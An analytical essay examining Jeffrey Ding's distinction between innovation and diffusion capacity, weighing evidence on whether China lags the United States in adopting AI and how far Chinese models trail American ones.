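Papers and patents record inventions, but they don't show how widely people use those inventions. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that widespread use matters more than invention to a country's economic future, and that China is weaker at getting inventions widely used than its papers and patents suggest.

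### Invention and use

Ding (2023), in *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce new technology, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and use new technology across its economy. Ding treats papers and patents as signs of innovation capacity. The two capacities usually go together, since the country that invents something has a head start in using it. When they diverge, Ding expects predictions of economic growth based on papers and patents to be misleading. Ding cites a study by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, which found that measures of how information about new products and processes spreads tracked later productivity better than patenting rates and research spending did.

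Ding thinks the distinction matters especially for AI, which many economists call a general-purpose technology. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries, and brings its full benefits only after its users have made further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Ding notes in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that electricity raised productivity only once power generation had improved and factories had reorganised.

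The main historical warning comes from the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. It launched the first satellite, produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States, and by 1970 spent a larger share of its national income on research than any other country. Many Western scholars and officials concluded that it was becoming a technological giant. But in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Ding cites a comparison of countries across nine areas of technology in which the Soviet Union was the most successful at pioneering inventions and the least successful at adopting them throughout its economy. The CIA reported in 1969 that every major Soviet industry used technology that was, on average, behind that of the United States and Western Europe. By the 1970s, Soviet productivity growth was slowing.

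The Soviet case shows that a country can do very well on measures of innovation and still fall behind, but it doesn't show that China will. Soviet factories faced almost no competition, so they had little reason to adopt better methods, while Chinese companies compete fiercely with each other.

### Is China slow to adopt technology?

Ding sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, WIPO's ranking of countries, into measures of innovation capacity and measures of diffusion capacity. For example, he counted the quality of a country's top three universities as innovation, and the links between universities and businesses as diffusion. In the 2020 index, China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9. For diffusion, China's average rank was 47.2 and the United States' was 26.9. Ding calls the gap between China's two results a "diffusion deficit".

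Most of the other evidence concerns the technologies that AI depends on:

- China ranked 83rd in the world, 67 places below the United States, in an index of access to and use of information technology.
- More than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate.
- A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had started using data-based predictions to improve their work.
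- In 2020 and 2021, the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and China had 29. Ding uses this as a minimum standard for training ordinary AI engineers.

Much of this is out of date. The ranking of 83rd comes from a 2017 report, though Ding was still using it in 2024. The university measure is itself based on papers, and China has since overtaken the United States in the number of authors at NeurIPS, so many more Chinese universities probably qualify now. Ding also told Congress in 2023 that the United States consistently had more AI conference papers than China, but that is no longer true at NeurIPS.

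The evidence on industrial robots has also changed. Ding, citing Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020, listed them among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. The 2026 AI Index ranks China first in the world for industrial robot installations. Robots per worker would be a fairer test of diffusion, because a national total favours a country with so many factories, but the ranking still makes it hard to describe China as reluctant to use robots.

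Contrary to Ding's findings, the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI, citing its ports, power grids, hospitals and factories. Research by Rithmire and Chen, summarised by Harvard in 2026, describes how the central government's targets quickly become orders to local officials. The city of Liuzhou, for instance, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its machines into local car supply chains. UBTECH also has 4,091 patent filings, which shows that a company can file many patents and also use its inventions.

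But a city can pay for robots in a few car plants while small firms elsewhere use no AI. Ding's test is whether AI reaches small and medium-sized businesses in places like Qinghai, an inland Chinese province, or Iowa. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* says cloud computing is still a Chinese weakness and warns that different measures of digital capability lead to different conclusions.

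Direct evidence on the use of AI is thin on both sides. Ding relies partly on a 2023 Chinese media report, which found that many companies didn't really use large AI models. Ding acknowledges that the problem isn't unique to China, citing a 2024 survey in which only 7% of Americans used ChatGPT every day. That survey didn't cover China, so it can't show which country was ahead. A newer survey by an American think tank covered 1,181 firms across both countries. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) sums up the survey's finding on China's AI "in physical world" as "awesome". That fits the robot figures but doesn't settle how small firms use AI in offices and shops.

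The diffusion deficit was a reasonable reading of the data up to about 2020. Current evidence still supports it for cloud computing, contradicts it for robots and is inconclusive for AI.

### Ding's view in 2025 and 2026

Ding kept to this argument in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), proposing a national strategy for spreading AI through the American economy. The paper contrasts a decades-long "diffusion marathon" with the sprint that many national security officials imagine. These officials expect the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most tasks, to win a lasting advantage within a few years.

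In an interview published by the South China Morning Post in February 2026, and partly reproduced in the blog post *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding named highly cited AI papers as one of the indicators that get too much attention. Ding credited the Trump administration with recognising that slow adoption holds AI back, but said its policies overall had done much more harm than good to America's ability to spread the technology. A few months earlier, Ding had still judged the United States "well positioned to win" the race to diffuse AI.

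That judgement appeared in a debate about Ding's book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in the journal Asia Policy. One reviewer, Kang (2025), objected that size could make up for weaker productivity. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per person to have an equally large economy. Ding replied that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population consumes resources that a government could otherwise use abroad. The two disagree about what makes a country powerful, which better data on technology adoption wouldn't resolve.

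### Economic growth or an arms race?

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the case for diffusion concerns economic growth. It has less bearing on prestige, control of supply chains and military power, where putting innovation first may be right. We therefore can't use that case to dismiss every worry about Chinese AI research.

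Even so, the limit doesn't make paper and patent counts a measure of military strength. A paper on crop disease adds as much to China's total as one on guiding missiles, and the most sensitive military work may never appear in public. American researchers can also read what Chinese researchers publish, so an open paper gives China little that its rivals can't use. Patents valid only in China don't bind the American armed forces.

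Diffusion also matters inside armed forces. Ding points out that a military may be the first to field a new system and still take a long time to spread it through its units. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) says the Pentagon's latest AI strategy treats adoption as the race. But officials who think AGI will decide the contest need to know who has the best models. On either view, someone who cites paper counts as evidence of an arms race still has to show which military has better AI or uses it more.

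### Why paper counts miss the best models

Companies made 91.6% of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but they account for fewer and fewer of the most-cited papers. They had 17 papers in the top 100 for 2021 and only 6 in the provisional top 100 for 2024.

The most likely reason is that companies now have more to lose by publishing. A lab that finds a better way to train a model can sell access to the model and keep the method secret. OpenAI's much-cited technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's test results but left out its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Citations to that report count the same as citations to a paper that explains its methods in full, and research that companies never publish isn't counted at all.

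Secrecy could also distort the comparison between countries. If American companies withhold more of their research than Chinese ones do, paper counts will understate American work on the best models. Such a bias is plausible because the leading closed models are American, while the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. But a company can release a model without explaining how it made it.

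Counting models avoids some of these problems. By either of the AI Index's counts for 2025, American organisations made about 1.7 times as many notable models as Chinese organisations did. But a model can qualify as notable just by being highly cited, so it needn't be a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. To see who has the best models, we have to compare their performance.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

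In a separate argument, Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao wrote in the June 2023 Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that China trailed its competitors by "years, not months" in large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. They blamed censorship, a shortage of good Chinese-language training data, and dependence on other countries for new approaches and chips. Of the Chinese models they examined, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese chips.

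This claim is about innovation capacity, and the argument about diffusion doesn't depend on it. Ding distinguished the two in 2024, writing that some Chinese models had beaten Western ones on certain tests while Chinese businesses still struggled to use AI.

In December 2024, Ding was still calling China "very much a fast follower" in EIG's podcast *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*. A month later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked through problems step by step before answering, as OpenAI's o1 had done the previous September. R1 supports the idea that China was following American companies, but by then it was only months behind.

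The AI Index gave the top American model a 2.7% lead in March 2026. That lead is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how long China would need to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days, by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index of AI performance and finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it.

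On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached the same score 64 days before that release. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its release.

Other measures give longer gaps. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports a wider gap in cybersecurity.

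| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Top American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model and the first closed model to match it, general ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

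Only the first row compares the two countries directly. The others compare open-weight models with closed ones, which works as a rough substitute as long as the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. China is less far behind than these figures suggest if a Chinese company has a closed model better than Kimi, and further behind if American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, as Raschka notes they may. China leads among open-weight models, since the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier.

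The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer gap may be more accurate.

In cybersecurity, a model that is months behind the leading models can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases. The fixes had been published but hadn't yet reached users.

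### Were the papers an early sign?

There is a good reply to all this. China's research output grew first and its models caught up afterwards, so perhaps the counts were tracking a growing number of skilled researchers who would sooner or later build better models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has also cited China's AI research talent as a reason that it could overtake the United States, according to an article from The Conversation. (Huang has an interest in the matter, because Nvidia wants to sell chips to China.)

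Past forecasts give the reply some support. In 2021 the NSCAI warned that China could overtake the United States, citing China's share of breakthrough papers. Ding criticised the commission for relying on measures of innovation. China hasn't overtaken the United States, but the commission's warning has proved more accurate than "years, not months" on the narrow question of how good Chinese models would become.

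The total number of papers was a much worse guide. By Hung's count, China passed the United States in total papers almost two decades before it had competitive language models. India and Europe both publish more AI papers than the United States, but the leading models in Raschka's comparison are all American or Chinese.

More selective counts of papers are a better guide to who leads in AI. China had moved ahead in highly cited AI papers by 2021, a few years before its models came close to the American ones. China and the United States are far ahead of every other country in NeurIPS authors, as they are in models. We'd expect this if building a frontier model takes a large group of strong researchers. Patents don't track model strength in the same way, since IFI CLAIMS found none from DeepSeek and very few from OpenAI or Anthropic.

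China could also have caught up by borrowing from American companies, which have published many of their methods and some of their models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was only 71 days behind the best closed models when it was released for download in 2024. But Indian and European developers could download it too, so free access can't explain why China in particular caught up. Ding has pointed out that foreign inventions are hard to absorb without the unwritten knowledge of people who work in the field. Even a country that mainly follows others therefore needs many good researchers, and the selective counts are a reasonable sign of whether it has them.

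Money and chips also matter, and a count of papers measures neither. China leads in NeurIPS authors, but its models are still behind. Limited access to advanced chips is an obvious possible explanation, and one that Ding, Toner and Xiao listed in 2023. That constraint may be loosening. Hao Chen told the Harvard Kennedy School that DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, which are made in China.
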